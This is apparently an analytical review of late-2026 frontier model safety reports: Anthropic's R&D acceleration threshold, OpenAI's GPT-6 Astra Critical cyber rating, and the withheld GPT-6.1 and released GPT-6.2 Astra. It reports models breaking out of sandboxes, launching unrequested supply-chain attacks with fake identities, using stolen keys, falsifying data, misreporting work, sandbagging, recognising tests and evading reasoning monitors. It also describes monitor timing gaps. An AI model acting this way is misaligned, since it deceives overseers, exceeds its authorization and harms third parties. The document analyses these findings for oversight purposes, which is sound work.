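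However, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model. A sandbox with an obvious hole and useful files just outside it looks like a test. The fall from 39% to 3.1% may have happened because the models became less willing to break out, better at recognising tests, or both. Anthropic accepts that this makes behaviour in real use harder to predict. It also relies on records of internal use, monitoring during training, outside tests and studies of the models' internal activity.

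It would help to know how often the models broke out when they showed no sign of suspicion. The improvement would be more convincing if that rate had fallen as steeply, though a model can suspect a test without writing it down. Ryan quotes a general warning from Anthropic that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", which applies here.

The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR all tested the model before its release. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2's safeguards blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's in early use, and said they were just as robust. That would help biologists and security researchers whose harmless questions had set off the filters.

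### Has AI doubled the pace of Anthropic's research?

METR had far better access for its work on automated R&D than for its review of the misalignment claims. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. The company gave it data on training, computing power and unreleased models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR interviewed about 15 employees but did not have unrestricted access to the internal systems or the unreleased models.

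METR published two documents on November 5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low. But it considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold, which METR treats as an early warning.

The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates how much faster the company's models are improving. METR used an index that combines many benchmark results into one score, and found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. At that rate, Anthropic had made roughly two years of progress at the earlier pace in one year. Anthropic had published lower estimates in its system cards earlier in the autumn.

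| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 card | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic, card for the smaller Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR, November 5 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.2 card | 1.88 times (95% interval 1.62 to 2.28) |

Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher than the one in the Haiku card because METR's includes newer, unreleased models. The choice of method affects the figure more. Lorica reports that METR's estimates ran from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. The index also favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Both could make the speed-up look larger than it is.

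METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI use accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Staff who used the newest internal model reported being around 12 times as productive on average. METR gave this figure very little weight because it came from quick Slack polls, and because one person's faster work does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

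These figures are compatible with Anthropic's finding that it had not met the threshold. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, it raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, which is less than a doubling. At the top of METR's interval, the same calculation gives about 2.4. Whether Anthropic met the threshold therefore depends on whether it counts all of the acceleration or only the part due to AI. Anthropic's August wording about the pace of progress could mean either. In the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic asked whether internal use of the model had sped up its research by a factor of two, which is closer to counting only AI's part.

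thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who concluded from the report and from Anthropic's policy that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already. thezvi made the same case against the Mythos 5.2 card. Anthropic had recalculated its estimate 100 times, and 32 of the results were 2 or higher, so he argued that it could not rule out a doubling. By the standard Anthropic had applied to Opus 4 in 2025, a one-in-three chance would surely have been too high.

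Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence. Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made its work harder to verify, but thought that publishing the details would give competitors a roadmap. This is a serious reason, though the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial interests, as McCandlish acknowledged.

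Anthropic took one step to limit the danger from Mythos 5.2, the model it released. During training, it kept some skills that could speed up AI development, such as designing better language models, at about the level of Opus 5.5. thezvi suspected that it did this partly to stay under the threshold. The limits mainly affect customers. METR had tested an early version that was stronger at AI research, and Anthropic's staff also had the newer Model 4.

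The day after it released Mythos 5.2, Anthropic updated the prospectus for its planned share sale to say that it had met the R&D threshold. The policy applies when the company can "observe or expect" enough acceleration, and Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models. This is compatible with its finding about Mythos 5.2, but anyone who had read only the system card would have thought that the threshold had not been met.

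## GPT-6 Astra: a Critical cybersecurity rating

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the highest on its scale. Two days later, it began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's policy called for work on a Critical model to stop until the company had set standards for handling it, so the quick release needs some explanation.

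### What High and Critical require

The levels come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A High model needs security controls during development and, before deployment, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

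| Cybersecurity | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general goal |
| During development | Security controls; protection against misalignment before large-scale use inside OpenAI | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk. Until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard, it must halt further development |
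| Before release | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk |

A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. A model counts as Critical if it can develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems "without human intervention". It also counts if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish when given only a general goal.

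The step from High to Critical is smaller than it sounds. OpenAI explained in an earlier post that a model rated High might already develop working zero-day attacks on well-defended systems. A model rated Critical can do this across many important systems without a person's help.

The halt is the strictest rule in the table, and it is hard to tell whether OpenAI followed it. The 2025 framework sets no Critical standard. OpenAI wrote in it that it had no Critical models and expected to update the document before it had one. On August 18, 2026, after OpenAI had announced that Astra might be Critical, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the framework. When OpenAI confirmed the rating two weeks later, its announcement linked to the 2025 version.

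OpenAI did write new security requirements in August, and it stopped the Astra work that failed to meet them. This followed the purpose of the rule more closely than the wording, because the framework called for the standard to come first. OpenAI wrote the requirements in a hurry, with the model already running, and outsiders had no published standard to compare them with. OpenAI could still argue that these requirements were the missing standard, and that work meeting them could therefore continue.

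By November, some of the changes had become regular practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to employee use, and another before it reaches customers. OpenAI also decided to train its most advanced models without live internet access.

Under the 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, the company's leaders make the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team, the staff behind this process, in July. OpenAI says the team remains.

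### From "cannot rule out" to a finding

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra played no part in the attack, but OpenAI responded with a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, which halted some of Astra's training.

On August 6, OpenAI concluded from the previous few days of tests and from expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic had made the same kind of precautionary classification for Opus 4, as had OpenAI for ChatGPT agent. Those classifications mostly affected how the companies released a product, while Astra's immediately restricted what OpenAI could do with the model in its own research.

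The company paused any internal activity involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. These included isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and encryption of the model's weights. The company also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes the burden of these precautions. A significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to the new environments, with safety research given priority. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was also on hold. The company estimated that monitoring a model added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run it.

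In this system, small classifiers check the model's internal activity with every token (a word or part of a word) it produces and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, or they should pause the activity. An agent could therefore keep working for about an hour after the system finds a concern. That is a long time for a model that can write its own attacks, so the isolated environments matter at least as much as the monitoring.

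OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28 and confirmed the Critical rating four days later. It said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened and tested its protections. The rating did not cause all of the delay, though. The two-week pause followed the Hugging Face attack and would probably have happened even if Astra had been weaker.

### The evidence for the rating

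Astra's most quotable result, 100% on ExploitBench, is some of the weaker evidence. The benchmark has 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model gets five attempts at each flaw and receives full credit if any attempt lets it run code of its choice. Because the flaws are public, Astra may have learned about them in training. OpenAI reported in the system card that in one case Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then remembered a different flaw from a later year and exploited that one instead.

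To deal with this, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, while writing much less text. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Astra could not have memorised those, so they are much better evidence of its ability than the perfect score.

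OpenAI's specialists also had Astra attack a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system. The model built a full attack on the browser that started when someone opened a web file, escaped the sandbox, and ran commands on the computer. On the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account complete control. An outside company, Irregular, did some of OpenAI's testing.

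These results show that Astra can do serious damage to software that experts have spent years protecting. They are less conclusive on whether it can do so in "many" critical systems, as the definition requires, because the examples OpenAI described in detail are mostly browsers and their engines, plus one operating system. Astra also failed more often than it succeeded on ExploitGym, another benchmark of working attacks, where it scored 42.4%, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

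The announcement also paraphrases the definition loosely. OpenAI wrote that Astra can find and exploit flaws "without a person guiding each step", which leaves room for occasional intervention, but the threshold's wording is "without human intervention". The rating is best read as OpenAI's judgement of all the evidence, some of it unpublished. If OpenAI was wrong, it was probably too cautious, because it had little to gain from giving itself unnecessary security work.

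In the other two categories, OpenAI rated Astra High for biology and chemistry and below High for AI self-improvement.

### The public version

On September 3, OpenAI began giving selected organisations access to Astra and planned to extend it to Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans over the following days. Two days earlier, it had declined to give a date for the broad release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). By the end of the month, OpenAI was also using Astra to run "dots", a line of always-on agents.

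Paying for Astra does not give users access to its most dangerous capabilities. Android Central reported that the public version helps with defensive work, such as checking code for security problems, but blocks the creation of exploits. OpenAI first gave access for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, and planned to extend it to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

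Several layers of protection limit ordinary subscribers' access to those skills. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests, classifiers check conversations as they happen, and other systems look for abuse afterwards. If OpenAI considers an account high risk, Astra refuses a wider range of its requests, and monitoring covers more of its activity to make it harder to hide an attack by spreading it over several conversations.

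On a set of cyber jailbreak tests, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell by about four-fifths. This comparison probably overstates the improvement somewhat. According to the system card, OpenAI designed the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests to defeat earlier models, so a low score for Sol was to be expected. However, half of those prompts came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, so Astra is less likely to have simply learned the test.

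The other main safeguard targets the model rather than the user. Classifiers monitor Astra's reasoning and actions and stop anything that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the user may then have to review the action before the task continues. For developers who use OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops.

OpenAI warned customers that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks and tasks with no obvious link to cybersecurity. It expected the checks to cause more disruption at launch than it wanted in the long term.

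### What improved and what got worse

OpenAI had to show both that customers could not misuse Astra's abilities and that Astra would not misuse them on its own initiative. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, often by a wide margin.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
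| Worked around an access warning | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside its assignment during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended bad outcome in simulated office work, with the usual rules on asking for confirmation | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Showed in its reasoning that it suspected a test, in simulated coding work | 2.8% | 9.6% |

OpenAI based the third test on the Hugging Face attack. It gave each model nearly impossible hacking problems, but the model could get the answers more easily by breaking into a system that it had no permission to attack. Astra never did this. OpenAI cautioned that the test used only two such systems and that a score of zero would not prove that Astra respects limits everywhere.

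The last row is a change for the worse. OpenAI checked whether written suspicion explained Astra's good results in simulated coding work by removing every task in which either model had shown suspicion. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so written suspicion, at least, does not explain the improvement.

OpenAI also found that monitoring the model's reasoning had become a less reliable way to detect bad behaviour.

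Another regression is more relevant to cybersecurity. Astra searched for login details and secret keys more often than Sol, although it drew fewer flags overall. In one simulated task, a user asked it to find out why people were getting duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages on Slack, the workplace chat system, without asking permission. It was probably trying to finish the task. But intruders also use stolen keys to move between systems, and Astra is better than any earlier OpenAI model at the later stages of such an attack.

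Astra received only 34 serious flags of any sort across the whole simulation, or about one in every 1,600 tasks. OpenAI based the simulation on its own employees' work, so it regards the result mainly as evidence about risk inside the company and less as a direct measure of what customers would see.

### Unrequested attacks in the UK tests

The UK AI Security Institute ran a test similar to OpenAI's and got a much less favourable result. It gave Astra difficult hacking challenges to see whether the model would attack someone else's software to complete them. In the simulated setting, earlier attempts had failed and the internet appeared to be available by accident. Other AI models simulated all the responses, so Astra could not reach any real system.

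Without being asked, Astra sometimes carried out supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. It wrote malicious code and submitted it to an open-source project. It created fake identities to deceive the project's developers, and made some honest contributions first to win their trust. According to the OpenAI system card, Astra did this in 60 of 499 runs (12%).

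This is hard to reconcile with Astra's score of zero on OpenAI's planted targets, but the tests were different. OpenAI planted two systems the model could attack, while the UK institute simulated a whole internet. Astra may have learned to leave a suspicious target alone without learning to stay within its assignment in general. The card gives no figure for Sol, Astra's predecessor, on the institute's test, so we can't tell which model behaved better.

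In a sample of runs where attacks were more likely, Astra always considered what it was allowed to do, and often went ahead anyway. It frequently tried to ask the user for permission (81%), but sometimes (27%) continued after receiving only automated replies. In some of those cases, it had recognised that no person had answered.

When the institute explicitly prohibited internet use, this behaviour fell from 60 of 499 runs to 2 of 500. Customers can therefore remove most of the risk by stating the limits. But people forget to do so, and the July attack on Hugging Face happened inside a company that knew its models well.

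The largest doubt about the test is whether Astra thought the simulation was real. It often considered that the environment might be fake, and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in it. If it attacked only when it had worked out that the environment was fake, the result would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves in real use. The institute was still running experiments on this when OpenAI published the card. It also noted that in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly decided that parts of a real environment were simulated before they overstepped. A model that attacks only when it thinks its environment is fake could therefore still attack a real one by mistake.

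In a separate test, the institute found no case in which Astra sabotaged AI safety research without prompting. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test a nearly final version. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Astra showed awareness of being tested in at least four out of ten samples. Because of this and the short testing time, Apollo did not consider the low rates substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

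### Should a Critical model be on sale?

OpenAI says that whether to release a model depends on the risk left after safeguards, not on the model's raw ability alone. On September 1, it wrote that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". This is consistent with its framework, which allows a Critical model to be sold under certain conditions.

There are good arguments for OpenAI's decision to sell Astra. Keeping it off the market would not have removed the danger inside the company, where the Hugging Face attack began. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented that attack. Defenders also need capable models to find flaws before criminals do. Anthropic was already selling Fable 5, which has comparable underlying capabilities, to the public with its own filters, so withholding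 Astra would not have kept this class of model from the public.

The case against releasing Astra widely is that the damage could be enormous and an attacker needs to succeed only once. OpenAI warns in its own framework that a model at this level could let a single actor cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems. Before other safeguards apply, Astra lets through about a fifth as many jailbreak attempts as Sol did. But each success is worth more to the attacker, and a popular product gives many people the chance to try. Releasing Astra only to vetted defenders, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, would have kept most of the defensive benefit with far fewer potential attackers.

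These arguments are hard to weigh because OpenAI has not said how much risk is acceptable and attaches no number to "sufficiently minimize". In 2025, ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it includes almost nothing about how certain the company must be that its safeguards work. Outsiders with access to Astra can test whether it is as capable as OpenAI says, but they can't test whether the remaining risk is low enough without knowing what level OpenAI considers acceptable.

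Selling the restricted version still seems defensible, mainly because the exploit-writing skills are not part of the ordinary product and OpenAI can tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model at any time. The sale would be easier to accept if OpenAI had published an estimate of how long a skilled team would need to break through all the layers of safeguards at once.

The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI may do this only if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, it admits the change publicly, and it stays more protective than the other developer. OpenAI did not rely on this clause when it made its case for Astra. If it does so in the future, a later model could have the same Critical rating as Astra but weaker protections.

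## GPT-6.1 Astra withheld and GPT-6.2 Astra released

On September 28, 2026, less than four weeks after GPT-6 Astra went on sale, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. On November 17, it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which has higher risk ratings than any model OpenAI had sold before. The company withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved, whereas the new rating for GPT-6.2 Astra describes what it can do. That difference helps explain why OpenAI released the model with the higher ratings, but it is harder to explain why GPT-6.2 Astra also got worse on a fault similar to one that led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra.

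### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal story, reported that the model had been more deceptive than its predecessors in internal tests. Saachi Jain, who leads safety training at OpenAI, said the model did badly on instruction-following tests. It was also dishonest with testers about what it had and hadn't done to reach its goal, and it used outside tools and services without asking permission.

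CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* put the phrase "didn't quite meet the bar" in its headline. Blaze Media's *OpenAI cancels its latest chatbot* (2026) has the full remark, in which Jain said the model fell short "in terms of staying within scope and authorization" and in how it reported back to users about its work.

Suppose a user asks a model to fix an error in one program. If the model also rewrites a second program, it has gone outside its scope. If it uses a password it happened to find, it has exceeded its authorization. If it then reports that the repair passed every check when it skipped half of them, the false report is worse than it would be alone, because the user has no reason to look for the other two problems.

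"Didn't quite" suggests a near miss, but neither Engadget nor Blaze Media gave any scores. OpenAI usually publishes a system card when it releases a model, so a model it never releases may have no public results. Outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra narrowly missed a fixed pass mark or whether staff judged its results as a whole to be not good enough.

Jain also said that in safety and alignment "there's always a trade-off". One likely trade-off is between caution and usefulness, since a model that stops to ask permission will finish fewer tasks on its own. Customers buy a flagship model largely to do long tasks unsupervised, so OpenAI would have had a commercial reason to accept some overreach.

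Engadget reported that OpenAI had told The New York Times a week earlier that its agents had targeted websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI's agents had also broken into Australia's public health insurance system and put ChatGPT users' images on photo-sharing sites in more than 50 cases. After these incidents, OpenAI would have found it very hard to defend a new flagship that was worse at staying within its permissions.

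Some of the coverage made GPT-6.1 Astra sound worse than the evidence supports. Blaze Media, a conservative outlet, compared it to a supervillain in a headline, but the alarming percentages in the article are for GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale. They come from the UK AI Security Institute's simulated hacking tests, in which GPT-6 Astra developed and tested an unauthorised attack 38.8% of the time, more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's own tests had shown GPT-6 Astra getting better at respecting limits. These conflicting results are a reason for caution about any later model that OpenAI describes as similar to GPT-6 Astra.

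Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, used the cancellation to argue for outside control. He had petitioned a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight, and he invited its chief executive, Sam Altman, to support the request if he meant what he had said about slowing down. The cancellation can support either side of that argument. OpenAI's tests found a problem and the company cancelled a planned launch because of it, which is how its internal process is supposed to work. But the company also chose the tests, set the safety standard and decided how much to publish.

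News reports described the decision as a cancellation. In November, OpenAI described it as holding a model back "when we need more time to meet our safety standards", which sounds more temporary. Both descriptions are partly right, because OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra as a product but planned to keep its base model, the network before it is trained to carry out tasks. According to Engadget, the company would look for the root cause of the faults and then use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour.

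OpenAI withheld version 6.1 only of its flagship model, Astra. It upgraded its cheaper model, Sol, to version 6.1 at its developer conference a few weeks after launching GPT-6 Astra, according to Webtekno's Turkish-language report *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*. OpenAI also released GPT-6.1 Terra in October.

### What got worse in GPT-6.2

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 begins with a summary of the main safety findings. Several are unfavourable, and thezvi credited the company for stating them plainly. The table pairs each one with the most relevant measure OpenAI described.

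| Finding | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Astra and Sol are the most capable models it has released for cybersecurity tasks | Fewer people can get a version with reduced cyber refusals |
| Astra meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement | More monitoring for misaligned behaviour, and stronger containment during internal training and evaluation |
| Both models resisted jailbreaks less well in some tests | It changed where both models draw the line on high-risk requests |
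| Both models more often leave out known obstacles when they report on their work | General monitoring for misaligned behaviour |
| Astra shows more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did | General monitoring for misaligned behaviour |
| Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning, in some tests | Monitors that also look at its actions |

The responses to misuse are more specific than the responses to misalignment. If a model refuses too little, a developer can expand the range of requests it refuses, but it is much less clear what to adjust when a model recognises tests or writes reasoning that reveals less. thezvi saw no sign that OpenAI had a plan to stop models from evading monitors.

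#### Cybersecurity and jailbreaks

The Critical rating did not change, so only tests can show how much cyber ability has grown. According to thezvi, one outside tester, the UK AI Security Institute, placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the frontier for cyber ability, while another, Irregular, found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. These results are compatible because GPT-6 Astra was already at or near the frontier.

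GPT-6.2 Astra's running cost may have changed more than its ability. OpenAI reports that the model beat its predecessor by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, while costing less than a third as much to run. If the saving is similar for hacking, an attacker who gets past the safeguards could make more than three times as many attempts for the same money. A rating based on the hardest task a model can do would not reflect that increase.

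Changing the refusal boundary is a reasonable short-term response to the jailbreak regressions, but a model that refuses more borderline requests will stop some legitimate users as well as some attackers. It may also be as easy to deceive as before about whether a request is acceptable. thezvi considered the regressions only partly mitigated.

OpenAI also strengthened its protection against unauthorised distillation, in which someone trains another model on many of the first model's answers. A copy made this way could have some of GPT-6.2 Astra's skills without its refusals or monitors.

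#### Biology

Both models kept the High rating for biology and chemistry. Astra did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on the tests for High and made small progress on the tests for Critical. Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found both gains and losses. Two leading experts thought Astra was weak overall at coming up with threats.

thezvi's preferred explanation is that Astra recognised the tests and held back, whether or not it did so as a deliberate choice. Developers call this sandbagging. He saw possible signs of it in Astra's answers to SecureBio and in some of the UK institute's work. This would explain why the results conflict, but so would ordinary differences between the tests, and a slight fall in a score needs no special explanation. The conflict is still a good reason not to take the flat scores as proof that the model's ability in biology has stopped growing.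 OpenAI doesn't seem to assume that it has, because it has begun preparing for a model that crosses the Critical threshold in biology, starting with a detailed analysis of four scenarios.

#### Tests and monitors

OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially those where the model works as an agent. A similar score is less reassuring than it used to be if the newer model is better at recognising a test. thezvi also pointed out that models keep getting harder assignments, so a developer whose alignment scores stay level is falling behind.

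The decline in monitoring began with GPT-6 Astra. In September, OpenAI reported that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating. It found no evidence that the model was hiding messages inside innocent-looking text, and it called preserving the usefulness of written reasoning a core goal of its research. Eleven weeks later, GPT-6.2 Astra was even further from that goal.

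Monitors that see a model's actions as well as its reasoning can still catch some attempts at sabotage or escape, and thezvi accepted that this works for now. Actions are harder for a model to disguise than reasoning, because a model that steals a password, for example, still has to send it somewhere. But some harmful actions look like ordinary work, and then the reasoning may be the only clue.

### The High threshold for AI self-improvement

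Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model is High in this category if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a high-performing, mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. The Critical level requires a model that can do AI research without people, or AI progress about five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. Anthropic's nearest equivalent, a doubling in the pace of progress, falls between the two.

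In July, OpenAI found that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached High, and GPT-6 Astra was also below High in September. OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra its first external release at High, which does not rule out that its staff had already been using such a model for some time.

The card describes five tests for the High level.

| Test | Stage | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Initial | Work out why a real OpenAI experiment failed, using its code and logs |
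| KernelGen 1P | Initial | Write a small program that does a calculation on an OpenAI chip faster than an existing version, with the same output |
| NanoGPT | Secondary | Cut the time needed to train a small language model from scratch to a set level of accuracy |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Secondary | Improve an already trained language model at a given task, within fixed limits on time and computing |
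| MLE-Bench Revised | Secondary | Build a machine-learning model from competition data and make predictions on examples it has not seen |

These tests cover parts of a research engineer's job, so they suit the definition well. Each has a result that OpenAI can score, such as a training time or a correct diagnosis. None requires the model to decide which experiments are worth running, though that decision might be what limits progress at a company whose engineers all have excellent assistants. High scores are therefore better evidence that Astra is a useful assistant than that it makes OpenAI's research much faster.

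thezvi singled out the NanoGPT result as a huge jump. He took it as a sign of how quickly a model can go from not being much help with a task to being very helpful. This makes the threshold hard to plan for, because a developer that watches for steady progress may get little warning. He did not think the five tests gave a great picture by themselves but considered them good enough in combination with OpenAI's experience of using the model.

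#### Why Sol fell short

Only Astra met the threshold, but the two models are close on several broader measures. OpenAI reported that Sol came within half a point of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test, at about a fifth of the cost. thezvi noted that the gap was also very small on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, though it was much larger on a number of other tests. The different ratings therefore seem to reflect specific research skills rather than a large difference in general ability.

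A yes-or-no threshold can exaggerate a difference like this. OpenAI says many of its employees use Sol as their default model, including for technical work, so Sol probably speeds up the company's research too. For tasks both models can do, a team could run about five copies of Sol for the price of one Astra. The definition concerns how good each researcher's assistant is, which favours Astra, but total acceleration also depends on how much work the company can afford to give its models.

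#### What OpenAI fears at this level

OpenAI describes two main ways a model could cause harm. The first is by corrupting research that people later rely on. For example, it might change evaluation results, produce unsuitable training data, put weaknesses into research software or give researchers "misleading accounts of experiments". Any of these could look like normal work and do no immediate damage, but if automated checks and human reviewers missed the flaw, it could make later models less safe. The second is by getting hold of passwords or model weights and running without permission. Anthropic had listed very similar dangers for Mythos Preview in April.

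One of the regressions, in which the model leaves known obstacles out of reports on its work, bears directly on the first route. The omission might waste someone's afternoon in a business task, but in a safety experiment, a researcher who doesn't know that half the data failed to load may draw the wrong conclusion and build on it. This can do harm even if the model has no hidden plan. OpenAI gave "Blocker Deception" its own page in the card, which suggests that it takes the problem seriously.

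The rating is less informative about what customers can do with Astra. A rival developer could use it to speed up work on its own models, but a university laboratory could also use it to speed up research on making AI safer, and OpenAI can't easily tell their requests apart. Most of the danger OpenAI describes arises inside an AI company, where a model can access training systems and weights. As with GPT-6 Astra, withholding the model from the public would have left that danger in place.

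#### The change on launch day

According to the card's change log, OpenAI altered its passage on self-improvement on the day of the launch. In thezvi's paraphrase, the text first said the danger was coming and then said it might happen someday, though he thought the two versions were close enough. The edit did not change Astra's rating or the tests, so it has little bearing on how dangerous the model is now, but it does affect what a reader would conclude about the next few models. A company needs a plan and a date for a danger it expects, but can keep studying one it considers possible.

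### Who received the models

OpenAI released both models to paying customers on the first day.

| Starting date | What became available | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work and Codex | Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans |
| November 17 | Both models through the programming interface (API) | Developers and businesses |
| November 23 | GPT-6.2 in ordinary ChatGPT conversations | Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans |
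| No date given | GPT-6.2 in ordinary ChatGPT conversations | Free and Go plans |

API customers pay $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, 20% less than for GPT-6 Astra. Sol costs $2 and $10, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* reported that businesses could also use the models through Microsoft's Copilot products and Foundry platform. Webtekno reported that subscribers on the $200 Pro plan got a faster mode for Sol, while those on the $500 plan got it for both models.

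#### The chat version

The model used in ordinary conversations is an adapted version of Sol, according to Mynavi News' *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場* (2026), though people can still choose GPT-6. OpenAI rated the chat version Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, and gave it protections that correspond to those on Astra and Sol.

Geekweek adds that the chat version of Sol meets the High threshold for self-improvement. That is hard to reconcile with Sol's own rating, and the sentence Geekweek quotes from OpenAI mentions only the other two categories. Geekweek probably confused the chat version with Astra, unless adapting Sol for conversation made it much better at AI research, which would be odd.

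The new version is also safer in some respects. Its compliance with OpenAI's rules for difficult conversations with teenagers rose from 77–80% to 91–94%, so failures fell by more than half. The rules cover subjects such as eating disorders and emotional dependence. However, it refused slightly more legitimate requests in a set of difficult prompts and did slightly worse than GPT-6 Sol on extremist material in a test that combined text and images.

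*OpenAI переводит ChatGPT на GPT-6.2, но пока не для всех* (2026) reported that OpenAI had set no date for bringing GPT-6.2 to the Free and Go plans. In October, by contrast, the company had launched GPT-6 in ChatGPT for all 1.2 billion users. Free users had to wait for GPT-6.2's better protections for teenagers as well as its new abilities. Delaying those protections would be a strange result of a decision made for safety, so cost seems a more likely reason for holding the model back.

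#### Fewer refusals for approved users

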